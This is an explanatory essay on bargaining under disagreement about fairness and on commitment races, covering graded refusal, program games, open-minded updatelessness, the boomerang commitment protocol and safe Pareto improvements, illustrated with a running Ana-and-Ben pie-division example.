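Ana and Ben lost their whole pie because each answered a slightly excessive claim by refusing to deal at all. Refusing serves a purpose, because Ana would have reason to ask for more if Ben accepted whatever she asked for. But he only needs to make sure she doesn't gain by overclaiming, and that usually takes much less than destroying the pie. Graded refusal means rejecting an unfair offer just often enough, or imposing just enough loss on the other side, that they don't gain by making it.

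### Taking less, provided the other side does too

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's source code and so reach binding agreements. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives Ana and Ben (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives them (8, 8).

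Suppose Ben offers to cooperate in three of four rounds if Ana cooperates in all four. That gives her 9 and him 14, so he takes most of the gains. Yudkowsky thinks she should obviously refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read her code will offer her only this deal.

It is harder to know what she should do if Ben sincerely believes that (11, 13) is the fair outcome. He is then as indignant about (12, 12) as she is about (9, 14). If she accepts (11, 13), she rewards people for having convenient ideas about fairness, and if neither of them moves, they get (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests that they could both accept something like (10, 11). Ben gets less than the 12 he would have had under Ana's standard, so he hasn't gained by holding a different one. Ana gets less than the 11 she would have had under Ben's standard, so the same is true of her. Both still do better than 8. (The numbers are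 only illustrative. In this particular game, Ben could get at most about 12.67 if Ana got 11.)

The rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also ends up below its fair share, as you judge it. Splitting the difference between the two standards breaks this rule, because at the midpoint, (11.5, 12.5), Ben gets more than Ana thinks he deserves and so gains by disagreeing with her.

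Each agent can apply the rule by listing outcomes that start with the one it considers fair and get steadily worse for both sides. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the agent that wrote the list gives up 2 for every 1 the other side loses. The other agent writes a similar list, starting from the outcome it considers fair, and they settle where the lists meet.

In the worked example, Ana claims 0.667 of the pie under the Nash principle, and Ben allows her only 0.618 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle. The table shows where their lists would meet, depending on how much utility each agent makes the other lose for every unit it concedes.

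| Other side's loss per unit conceded | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.218 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.531 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.572 |

If the figure is 1, the lists never meet and both get nothing. Milder penalties waste less of the pie when the disagreement is sincere, and they still discourage greed. If both use 0.5 and Ana starts her list at 0.75 of the pie instead of 0.667, the lists meet at (0.495, 0.373), and she gets about 0.08 less than she would have with the smaller claim.

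### Each side gets what the other thinks fair

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed removing the penalty, so that each side would get what the other considers fair for it. In the four-round game, Ana gets 11 and Ben gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In the pie example, only the disputed slice goes to waste, leaving Ana with a utility of 0.618 and Ben with 0.577.

Under this arrangement, an agent's standard of fairness determines only what the other side gets, so it neither gains nor loses by exaggerating its claim. If Ana raises her claim to 0.75, she still gets 0.618, while Ben's utility falls from 0.577 to 0.5.

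Another commenter objected that this lets the other side harm you without losing anything itself. He imagined "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff and, when two options are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for you. A pirate in Ana's place would claim the entire pie. A tiny penalty would stop a pirate, but an agent willing to give up a little of its own payoff to hurt others needs a slightly larger one. Ana could also use the freedom to do harm as a bargaining tool, by threatening to harden her standard unless Ben softens his.

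A harsher penalty gives others a stronger reason to adopt your idea of fairness, but it destroys more value when they honestly disagree. The commenter who worried about pirates called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation, and thought that agents able to read each other's decision procedures perfectly could reduce the penalty almost to zero.

### Accepting with a probability just under 5/6

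These arrangements need outcomes between a full deal and no deal. In an ultimatum game, Ana can only accept or reject the offer, but she can create intermediate outcomes by choosing between the two at random.

A comment under Yudkowsky's essay applied this to the four-round game. If Ana accepts (11, 13) with probability 0.8 and otherwise defects, Ben expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as he would get under her standard. She expects 10.4. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), Mikhail Samin pointed out that Ana is still exploitable, because Ben loses nothing by making the unfair demand. She should accept slightly less often.

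Samin took the corrected rule from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky in which children learn to divide 12 "jellychips". Suppose Ana and Ben have $10 to divide. Ana thinks $5 each is fair, but Ben demands $6, leaving her $4. She accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Ben's expected payoff is then just under $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. Ana's is about $3.33, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused.

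| Ben's demand | Ana accepts just under | Ben expects just under | Ana expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (fair) | always accepts | $5 exactly | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The margin below each figure should grow with the demand, so that asking for $8 is a little worse for Ben than asking for $7. More generally, if F is the payoff Ana considers fair for Ben, X is what he demands and D is what he gets without a deal, her probability of accepting should be just under

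(F − D) / (X − D).

A reader of Samin's essay suggested a simpler rule, under which Ana accepts an offer with a probability equal to her share of the money, so she accepts a 40% share with a probability of 40%. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but Ana would turn down half of all even splits. Samin replied that under his rule Ana accepts as often as she can without becoming exploitable.

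In the worked example, Ben thinks Ana deserves 0.618, so he accepts her demand for 0.667 with probability 0.618/0.667, or about 0.927. She expects 0.618, and he expects 0.927 × 0.577 = 0.535. If Ben proposes and Ana may refuse, each expects 0.577.

| How they handle the disagreement | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both use a grim trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Ana proposes, Ben refuses by degrees | 0.618 | 0.535 |
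| Ben proposes, Ana refuses by degrees | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Each gets what the other thinks fair | 0.618 | 0.577 |

Graded refusal also keeps tiny disagreements from causing large losses. If Ben allowed Ana 0.666 of the pie instead of 0.618, he would refuse her demand about one time in a thousand. Halving the gap between their principles would roughly halve their losses.

But they could still feud if Ana took Ben's refusal as an attack. In *planecrash*, a child whose offer is rejected knows that nobody is punishing them, because all the children follow the same procedure. Ana would likewise need to understand that Ben is following a procedure rather than punishing her, even if she disagrees with his standard.

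### When refusing is dangerous

Samin extends the rule to threats, using a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100 and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5. He treats 2 each as the fair payoff. If Ben has committed to going straight, Ana should swerve with a probability of about 97%. Ben then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the fair 2. They crash 3% of the time, whereas they would crash every time if she never swerved.

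The more a conflict hurts the side making the demand, the less often the other side has to refuse. Suppose that failing to divide the pie led to a war in which Ana and Ben each lost 10. Ben would have to refuse Ana's demand less than half a percent of the time, and their expected payoffs would be 0.618 and 0.529, almost the same as before.

If war would instead give Ben a payoff of −10 and Ana a payoff of 0, he would still have to refuse her demand 7% of the time to make it unprofitable. His expected payoff would then be −0.19, whereas giving in would get him 0.577. Graded refusal is therefore least attractive against an opponent that doesn't mind fighting.

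Ben also needs to know what Ana stands to gain and lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which brings back all-or-nothing refusal. Ben should also refuse only threats, not what Parfit calls warnings. A bank that says it will repossess a house after missed payments is giving a warning, because it is protecting its own interests, and a borrower who randomly ignored it would just lose the house.

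How often Ben must refuse to deter Ana also depends on her other opportunities. Yudkowsky notes that charging a buyer an unfair price for half as many paperclips achieves nothing if the buyer can get the same offer again next door. If Ana could make the same demand to a second partner whenever Ben refused, and that partner followed the same rule, she would expect 0.663 instead of 0.618. To deter her, Ben would have to take the second partner into account and refuse more often.

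A similar problem arises when Ana can make another offer. Say she demands $9 of $10, then asks for $5 if Ben refuses. If he applies the rule to the first demand and accepts the second, she gets about $7.22 on average and he gets $2.78. Samin suggests turning down every offer until the other side makes its best one, and applying the rule only to that. But one reader pointed out that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. Ben can't always tell whether that has happened, and if he refuses to reopen talks, he will lose some good deals.

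Ana also needs some way to know that Ben will really refuse. When the die roll requires him to reject her demand for 0.667, he gives up 0.577 for no immediate benefit, so he is tempted to accept anyway. She may be able to read his code. If not, she has to rely on his record, and it takes dozens of bargains to tell him apart from someone who always gives in, because somebody who accepts 92.7% of such demands still has about a 5% chance of accepting 40 in a row.

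### Defining the fair point

All these rules start from an outcome that the agent considers fair, and Yudkowsky assumed that the agent had one. The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), proposed in 2022, is an attempt to define that outcome so that agents gain less from acquiring threats. Its basic definition is for games in which players can pay each other.

In the simplest case, Ben chooses which crop to plant and Ana can only pay him. One crop earns him 4 and Ana nothing, and the other earns him 3 and Ana 6. Under the ROSE value, she pays him just over 1 to plant the second crop. He ends up with about 4, which is what he could have earned without her payment, and she keeps the remaining 5 or so.

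Now suppose Ben can also plant the first crop and burn down Ana's barn, which would give him 4 and her −10. An older solution called the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value starts from the threat that gives Ben the greatest advantage over Ana and evenly splits the gains from avoiding it. It would give him 11.5 and her −2.5, so he benefits from being able to burn the barn. The ROSE value doesn't change, because burning the barn doesn't raise the most he could earn for himself.

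When both players can act, the calculation starts by giving one of them the initiative. That player chooses a strategy, expecting the other to respond selfishly, and pays the other just enough to cooperate instead. The other player then offers to guarantee the first player's resulting payoff in return for doing whatever is best for them jointly, and keeps what is left. The ROSE value is the average of the results from giving each player the initiative in turn.

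Where money isn't available, the method uses an exchange rate between the players' utilities, taken from the trade-off they face at the solution. In Ana and Ben's pie, let x be her utility and v his, so that x = 1 − v². Raising his utility slightly costs her 2v times as much. The solution is where they fall equally short of their best possible outcomes at this exchange rate:

1 − x = 2v(1 − v), so v = 2/3 and x = 5/9.

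Ana's fair share is therefore 0.556. Suppose Ben finds a way to threaten Ana with a loss of 1 if they fail to agree. Her fair share falls from 0.667 to 0.333 under the Nash principle and from 0.618 to 0.464 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, but it stays at 0.556 under ROSE. ROSE uses the disagreement point only to limit how much each side could ask for before the other walked away.

ROSE still rewards some threats. An agent can gain from a new action that hurts the other side only if that side doesn't comply. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties still have to argue over which one to use. For Ana and Ben, ROSE adds a fifth answer to the existing four. If she holds the Nash principle and he holds ROSE, they disagree about 0.111 of the pie instead of 0.049. A better definition of fairness prevents this kind of conflict only if both sides adopt it, so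 Ana and Ben would still need graded refusal, with Ben accepting her demand about 83% of the time.

### When the other side has already committed

Samin argues that the timing of the other side's commitment shouldn't matter. Ana accepts Ben's demand for $6 with a probability just under 5/6, whether he committed to it last year or decided on it this morning. Anyone who knows this has no reason to hurry, because committing early to $6 earns less on average than asking for $5. If everyone knew that everyone else followed this rule, they would have little reason to enter a commitment race.

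But Ben may have made his commitment before he knew anything about Ana. Suppose he expected half of the people he met to give in completely and the rest to follow the rule. Demanding $9 would then earn him nearly $7 on average. When he meets Ana, he slightly regrets the commitment but can't back out of it. Ana will get only 56 cents on average.

Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem, writing that penalties have to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make it worthwhile to claim more from everybody. If a tenth of people always give in, the rest must accept a demand for $9 less than 51% of the time to make it unprofitable, instead of just under 56%. If half always give in, the limit is 11%. If more than five ninths do, the demand is profitable even when everyone else always refuses it.

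In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni makes the general objection. Graded refusal solves the problem if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours, but he sees no good reason to be confident of either. Ana refuses to adapt to Ben's policy because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and Ben may refuse to adapt to hers for the same reason.

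Their positions are more alike than they first appear. In this table, Ana's expected payoff comes first:

| | Ben asks for $5 | Ben insists on $6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana refuses by degrees** | 5, 5 | About 3.33, just under 5 |
| **Ana always accepts** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

If Ana's policy is fixed, Ben does best to ask for $5. But if Ben's demand is fixed, Ana does best to accept it every time, since she gets $4 instead of $3.33. Each policy works by making the other side adapt, but neither determines who should adapt when both are already fixed.

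The researcher Martín Soto describes a further step, in which Ben checks which standard of fairness Ana uses and punishes her in proportion to its distance from his own. This would give Ana a reason to adopt Ben's standard, just as her rule gives him a reason to adopt hers. Ben's policy therefore seems attractive for the same reasons as Ana's.

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't play a game in which whoever thinks one level further ahead gets $9. They would act so that their opponents had no reason to try to outsmart them. If someone tried anyway, he said, he would refuse to give them what they wanted however sophisticated they became, and they would be the ones to suffer. Soto answered that the person refusing suffers too, and that never rewarding attempts to outsmart you is itself a fairness principle, which other agents may not share.

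Yudkowsky and Soto also disagreed about updateless agents in the discussion of Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky said that such an agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said that agents with different initial beliefs may let different facts about an opponent affect their behaviour, and so can still clash.

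Soto's argument seems right, but limited. Graded refusal ensures that Ben gains nothing from overclaiming against Ana, if she has judged his payoffs correctly. It also lets her keep part of the pie in most disagreements. It can't ensure that he asks for a fair amount or that she gets her fair share, and it can't protect her if he has committed to harming anyone who uses her standard. Yudkowsky has acknowledged a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

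It can also be hard to tell whom the rule should apply to. Samin would treat an opponent that behaves like a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. But as a reader of his essay pointed out, anyone would get out of the way of a real boulder, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Another reader thought companies already do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to negotiate. Samin's answer is to get out of the way of natural boulders but not of those that somebody sent to influence you, which requires Ana to know where the boulder came from.

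Another difficulty with Yudkowsky's method of descending lists is that both sides have to agree to use it. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which has good values, negotiating with one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down from a fight, and Clippy wouldn't mind a fight much anyway. It declines to use the lists because it reasons that Friendly would demand more if it knew the worst conflict was ruled out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the lists, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

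## Commitments that can respond to the other agent's commitments

Graded refusal gives Ben a reason not to ask for too much, but it does little for Ana if he fixed his demand before he knew she would refuse. Ana might do better to commit to a rule that takes Ben's commitment into account, rather than to 0.667 of the pie whatever happens. If Ben did the same, their rules might be compatible.

### Programs that read each other

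Game theorists study such rules in program games. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The standard example is a program by McAfee that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) quote it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

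Suppose Ana and Ben play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5. If Ana submits McAfee's program, Ben gets 3 by submitting an exact copy. Any other program gets him at most 1, because hers will defect. Submitting McAfee's program is therefore each player's best response to the other submitting it, and both cooperate without needing to threaten future punishment.

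However, the program requires an exact match, so if Ben adds even a blank line to his copy, both programs defect. A less strict program could ignore blank lines, but its owner would still have to decide which arrangement to enforce. For example, Ben could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time if Ana's always cooperates with it, and never otherwise. Accepting this gives Ana 1.2 on average, slightly more than the 1 she would get by refusing, and gives Ben 4.2. This arrangement can also be an equilibrium.

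### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a small bargaining problem to show how programs can read each other perfectly and still fail to agree. In it, Ana and Ben each send an AI assistant to arrange a meeting, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
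| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Ben might submit a flexible program that chooses Slot 2 unless Ana's code is "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. This program gets him his favourite slot from anyone who would give way and avoids a clash with anyone who never will. If Ana guesses that he will use it, her best program is "always Slot 1". But if Ben also guesses that Ana will submit a flexible program, he submits "always Slot 2" instead. The assistants then clash even though each has read the other's code, because their owners gave them no other instructions.

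Ana doesn't need to be very confident that Ben's program is flexible to take this risk. If she thinks it is either the flexible one or "always Slot 2", submitting "always Slot 2" guarantees her a payoff of 1. Submitting "always Slot 1" gets her 3 if his program is flexible and nothing if it isn't, so this choice has the higher expected payoff when she puts the chance of a flexible program above one third. Two flexible programs would also fail, since each gives way only to a rigid one.

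Ana and Ben had to write their programs before the programs could read each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a subjective equilibrium, in which each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, even if they are wrong.

### Looking first, or backing down

Ben could try to look at Ana's program before he writes his own. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why he might decide not to. Suppose Ana registers her program on a server that records visitors. She has a reason to make the program demand more from anyone who looked, because people who look probably do so to adapt to it. Ben could instead write his program without looking and have it lower its demand if the two demands clash, but Ana then has a reason to demand more from programs that do this.

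In the worked example, Ben should hold firm against Ana's ordinary claim only if he is at least 93% sure that she will give way. If Ana takes 0.9 of the pie from anyone whose program backs down, backing down is worth 0.316 to Ben instead of 0.577. Holding firm is then the better choice once he is just over 51% sure that she will give way.

Agents that reason alike might not need to see each other's commitments, because each could expect the other to reach the same conclusion. DiGiovanni doubts that this will always work, because two AIs with the same theory of rational choice could still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. A record of past decisions may not help much either, if the earlier stakes were lower and the other AI has since changed its mind about how others behave. He thinks it is more realistic to expect several clusters of similar agents, whose members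 can predict each other but not agents in other clusters. He concludes that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, though he doesn't conclude that conflict is inevitable.

### Exceptions for principles nobody considered

Ana could also keep her resolve to punish bullies but make an exception for anyone who follows a reasonable principle that she hadn't considered. Readers of *The Commitment Races problem* suggested exceptions like this to Kokotajlo, who thought they were pretty good but might have flaws that nobody had found.

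In the worked example, the clause prevents the war. Ana has never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, but she can check that it satisfies three of the four axioms behind her own, so she lets Ben follow it and takes 0.618. If Ben has a similar clause and also concedes, he asks for only 0.333, which leaves 0.049 for them to divide.

But Ben may have other principles available. The ROSE value would give him 0.444 of the pie, compared with 0.382 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. If he knows about Ana's clause, he has a reason to claim ROSE as his principle whether or not he believes in it. Ana could insist on proof that he adopted his principle before he learned of the clause. This would stop him from tailoring his principle to her clause, but it would favour agents that committed early and knew little.

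Kokotajlo's main reply was that a commitment with exceptions is still a commitment, and somebody has to choose the exceptions. Ana may need a very long time to think of all the right ones. Meanwhile, she may realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten her whatever she commits to. If she is a coward in his sense, she will add an exception for that kind of agent. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to become that kind of agent before she finishes her list.

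One reader suggested that an agent that had set off a grim trigger by mistake could apologise, pay compensation and sacrifice something to prove that the error was honest. This might work between agents that stay in contact. But if Ben decides what to do by simulating Ana for 100 steps of computation, he won't see an apology she makes at step 101.

### Agreeing on the facts, then on a principle

Jesse Clifton, who also worked on the Scheduling Game, suggested that agents could commit to a procedure. When Ana and Ben met, they would use some protocol to agree on a model of their situation, then apply a principle such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky to that model. They could commit early and still use everything they had learned by the time they met.

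Clifton's procedure would solve the earlier problem in which Ana and Ben both held the Nash principle, but Ana slightly misjudged Ben's utility, so their claims added up to 1.022 pies and they got nothing. Under the procedure, they would first agree on the facts and then calculate the same split.

Clifton acknowledged that each agent must still decide which principles it will accept, as the norm-adaptive agents did, and which protocols it will accept for agreeing on a model. The choice of protocol can be as contentious as the choice of principle. Ben's utility is his share of the pie raised to some power. The Nash principle gives him a third of the pie if that power is 0.5 and half if it is 1, so he has a reason to prefer a protocol that relies on his own account of what he wants.

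Clifton proposed giving the agent a trusted "deliberation module" that weighs arguments. The agent would follow its usual procedure unless the module judged that the other side had given good reasons to do something else. Kokotajlo liked this idea, provided that the module considered universal principles and natural points of agreement, and not which answer would get the agent the best outcome. Otherwise the agent would still threaten others when it expected them to give in, and would give in to threats itself. Neither knew how to build such a module, and Kokotajlo was wary of any new commitment because several that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

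### Discovering a possibility after committing

An updateless agent has a related problem, because it acts on earlier beliefs that may omit some possibilities entirely. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare this to playing a board game without knowing that one of its rules exists. An AI that commits early might likewise be unaware that its future counterparts could hold a particular view of fairness.

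A closed-minded updateless agent ignores such discoveries and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it *should* have assigned to the new possibility at the start, then switches to the policy that would have been best with that probability. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this as a way for the agent to change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

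Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken in which Ben can predict Ana's policy. Ana gets 0 if Ben swerves, −1 if she swerves for him, and −10 if they crash. She plans always to go straight, expecting Ben to foresee this and swerve, because it hasn't occurred to her that a driver might go straight no matter what. When Ben goes straight, she realises that such drivers might exist.

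If Ana decides she should have given them a probability of one half, going straight was worth −5 on average and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she decides she should have given them a probability of less than one in ten, she keeps going. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would swerve in both cases, and a closed-minded agent would keep going in both.

Open-mindedness could also save the pie. Insisting on 0.667 was Ana's better policy only if fewer than about 7% of her counterparts had committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle. When she first learns of that principle, she might well decide she should have expected it to be more common, and settle for 0.618.

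But other agents can exploit an open-minded agent. A flexible Ben who predicts how Ana will react can go straight on purpose, so that she thinks of stubborn drivers and swerves. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy according to its revised beliefs and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They consider a version that is open-minded except when this would let others exploit it, but they think it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In the example above, Ana would keep going even though she thought there was a 50% chance that Ben was stubborn. They prefer the version without this exception, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

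An open-minded agent might not stay open-minded. Other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Ana could therefore have a reason to become closed-minded before she meets Ben, which would restart the commitment race.

### A steering wheel that comes back

So far, Ana and Ben have tried to write commitments that would suit whoever they met. They could also change when their commitments take effect. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a modern version of Schelling's crossed letters, in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. The proposed boomerang protocol is meant to give such agents a chance to find out what the other has done in time.

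This approach requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that can establish when each agent published its commitment. The first rule is that every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, say one minute, and becomes binding only when that period ends, at its freeze time. No agent may shorten the period, because otherwise agents would race to shorten it.

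Under the second rule, agents can revoke a commitment while it is tentative. Before the freeze time, each agent submits a final decision to keep or revoke its commitment, scrambled so that nobody else can read it, and reveals the decision afterwards. This stops Ana from frightening Ben by showing him early that she has decided to keep going. The protocol enforces this by letting anyone who learns a final decision before the freeze time cancel the commitment, so Ben would probably cancel Ana's if she showed him her decision.

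The third rule concerns order. An agent can make its final decision depend on another agent's only if its own freeze time comes later.

In an example game of Chicken, each driver's payoff is −100 for a crash, 10 for going straight while the other swerves, and −20 for swerving into a shrubbery. The drivers have three minutes before they would collide.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Ana commits to going straight, with a freeze time of 1:01. |
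| 0:02 | Ben hasn't seen this yet and makes the same commitment, with a freeze time of 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Ben sends in a hidden decision to revoke his commitment if Ana keeps hers. |
| 0:55 | Ana sends in a hidden decision to keep hers. |
| 1:04 to 1:07 | Both reveal their decisions. Ana's commitment stands and Ben's lapses. |

Ana gets 10 and Ben gets −20, whereas both would have lost 100 if their first commitments had been final. Without the protocol, Ana's one-second lead would have been useless, because Ben learned of her commitment too late. The protocol gives him time to learn of it, and only he can respond. He could still refuse to revoke his own commitment and hope that she backs down, but he knows that she can't make her decision depend on his.

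In this outcome, one car still ends up in a shrubbery, so a fourth rule allows some bargaining. Ben can offer to make Ana's decision depend on a commitment of his that freezes later, and she can accept or reject the offer. For example, at 0:37 he might promise to stop his car, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if she gives up her commitment to go straight. If she accepts, she gets 11 and he gets −1. But she may hold out for a better offer until there is no time left to make one.

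A critic of the protocol objected that a driver in Ana's position would prefer an ordinary, irrevocable commitment. The reply was that she loses nothing under the protocol, because her commitment freezes first and Ben can't influence it. This seems right if both drivers use the system, but that is harder to ensure, since either could commit elsewhere. A driver could also announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to send it in. A driver who expects to play many more games might refuse to revoke, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

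If Ana and Ben used the protocol to divide their pie, whoever registered first would get the split they considered fair. Ana would end up with either 0.667 or 0.618, both far better than nothing. But "first come, first served" is itself a way of dividing the gains, and it favours fast agents. If Ben considers it unfair, he may regard Ana's early registration as bullying.

### Committing in stages

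Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, study commitments that players make over several rounds. In each round, each player can either give up some of their options, for a small deduction from their payoff, or wait. Players can also commit to making no further commitments. When neither player wants to commit further, they play the game with their remaining options.

Commitments that can respond to the other agent's commitments work very well when the players want the same outcome. In an example from Dutta and Ishii, Ana and Ben get 100 each if both cooperate and 80 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 20 and the other gets 90. Both playing safe is normally an equilibrium, because neither wants to be the only one who cooperates. But if Ana expected that outcome, she could commit to cooperating, which would lower her payoff only slightly, and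 Ben would then do best to cooperate too. Dutta and Ishii prove that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome if the players don't randomize in the commitment rounds. The players can reach it without either of them committing, as long as they are able to commit.

Even in Chicken, where the players want different outcomes, the results rule out an equilibrium in which both are sure to throw away their steering wheels. If Ben is going to throw his away, Ana does better to swerve without committing, since committing itself lowers her payoff. That leaves one equilibrium in which Ana gets her way and another in which Ben does. If each expects the equilibrium they prefer, they both commit and crash.

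Committing in stages can help in some games where each player is tempted to exploit the other. In another example, Ana and Ben get 1 each without commitments but could get 3 each by cooperating. Ana has an option that would get her 7 and make Ben lose 3 if he cooperated, and Ben has an option that would get him 7 and leave her with nothing. If Ben gave up his option first, Ana would commit to using hers, so Ana has to go first. Ben can then safely give up his option, and they cooperate. Opponents might disarm one step at a time in this way if they can find an order that makes each step safe.

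The ability to commit can also do harm. Dutta and Ishii describe a game in which each player would get 8 without commitments, but both may commit to giving up the option that leads to that outcome and get 6 instead. Making a commitment system voluntary therefore doesn't guarantee that it will help.

### Keeping a small overlap small

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that agents choose their commitments without looking at each other's, with terms meant to limit the damage if the commitments clash. Suppose Ana and Ben each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point their own share falls below 51%.

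They start with 50% each, and the first penalty reduces this to 49%. Both are now 2 points short, so each destroys 1 more point of the other's share, which leaves 48%. That makes them another point short, so each destroys another half point, and so on. Each reduction is half the size of the one before, so they end up with 47% each. If each destroyed a full point for every missing point, they would continue until nothing was left.

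The second penalty is meant to discourage bluffing. Without it, Ana could claim 70% in the hope that Ben had asked for only 30%. If she were wrong, she would still get 49%, as much as with a modest claim.

The same rule gives these results for larger claims:

| Each claims | Each ends up with |
|---|---|
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 65% | 5% |

The scheme protects agents that nearly agree, but the losses grow quickly as they disagree more. When the claims overlap by 0.049, as in the worked example, Ana would get 0.569 of the pie and Ben 0.285, about 85% in total.

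The essay's original, stronger argument was that nobody can influence Ana through a simulation until she looks at their commitments, so she can take her time, choose a claim that is likely to fit with other people's, and only then look. Four days after publishing the essay, its author noticed a problem. Ana could add an exception under which she gives in to opponents that made themselves as immovable as rocks before realising that she would make this exception.

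Under the essay's assumptions, she gains by adding the exception. She avoids a pointless fight with such opponents, and she doesn't encourage others to imitate them, because the exception excludes anyone it influenced. But if most agents add it, becoming a rock benefits agents who don't know that it does. A hasty agent can therefore gain by accident in a way that a careful agent can't deliberately copy.

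One reader argued that when Ana refuses a rock's demand, she is punishing the earlier decision to become a rock. If many unfair bargainers turn themselves into rocks, agents will learn to refuse all rocks, and the trick will stop working. The essay's author thought this might be right, but wondered how Ana's refusal could influence a mind too simple to predict it. Simple and complex minds may share enough of their reasoning for that to happen, but nobody in the discussion showed that they do.

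### Choosing a device

With these devices, Ana and Ben no longer have to agree in advance on 0.667 or 0.618. Depending on the device, they instead have to agree on which exceptions are reasonable, how to settle the facts, what probabilities they should have started with, or whose commitment came first. Each answer favours somebody, so each agent has a reason to commit to the device that suits it before the other does. They could adopt another device to settle that disagreement, but they would have to agree on that one too.

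Moving the disagreement can still be worthwhile if the agents don't yet know which device will favour them. Ana and Ben clashed much less often when they picked their principles at random than when each favoured the one that suited them. A rule about registration times or methods of settling facts may apply to thousands of future bargains, and it is hard to tell in advance who will gain from it overall. Once Ana knows she has the faster computers, she will want precedence to go to whoever registers first, and Ben will want a different rule. The proposal for the boomerang protocol recommends adopting it early for this reason.

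A device can also help if disagreeing about it does less damage than disagreeing about the pie. If Ana and Ben can't agree on a protocol, they lose 15% of the pie when they can fall back on graded penalties, but all of it when they have only grim triggers. Some clashes also come from bad timing rather than a disagreement about fairness. If Ben demanded 60% only because news of Ana's demand reached him a second too late, a delay gives him the chance to change his mind, and he may welcome it.

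## Safe Pareto improvements: making conflict cheaper without agreeing on fairness

The devices described so far are meant to bring Ana and Ben to a deal. Another approach is to reduce the harm if they never agree. Suppose they lead two countries that both claim a territory worth 10 to each of them. If they fight, Ana wins with probability 0.7 and the war reduces each side's payoff by 3, so she expects 4 and he expects 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries in this position could hold a lottery with the same odds instead. Ana would then expect 7 and Ben 3, and neither would have to accept the other's view of who deserves the land.

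The lottery is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their model, two people hand a game to delegates without knowing how the delegates will play it, and look for new instructions that leave both better off regardless.

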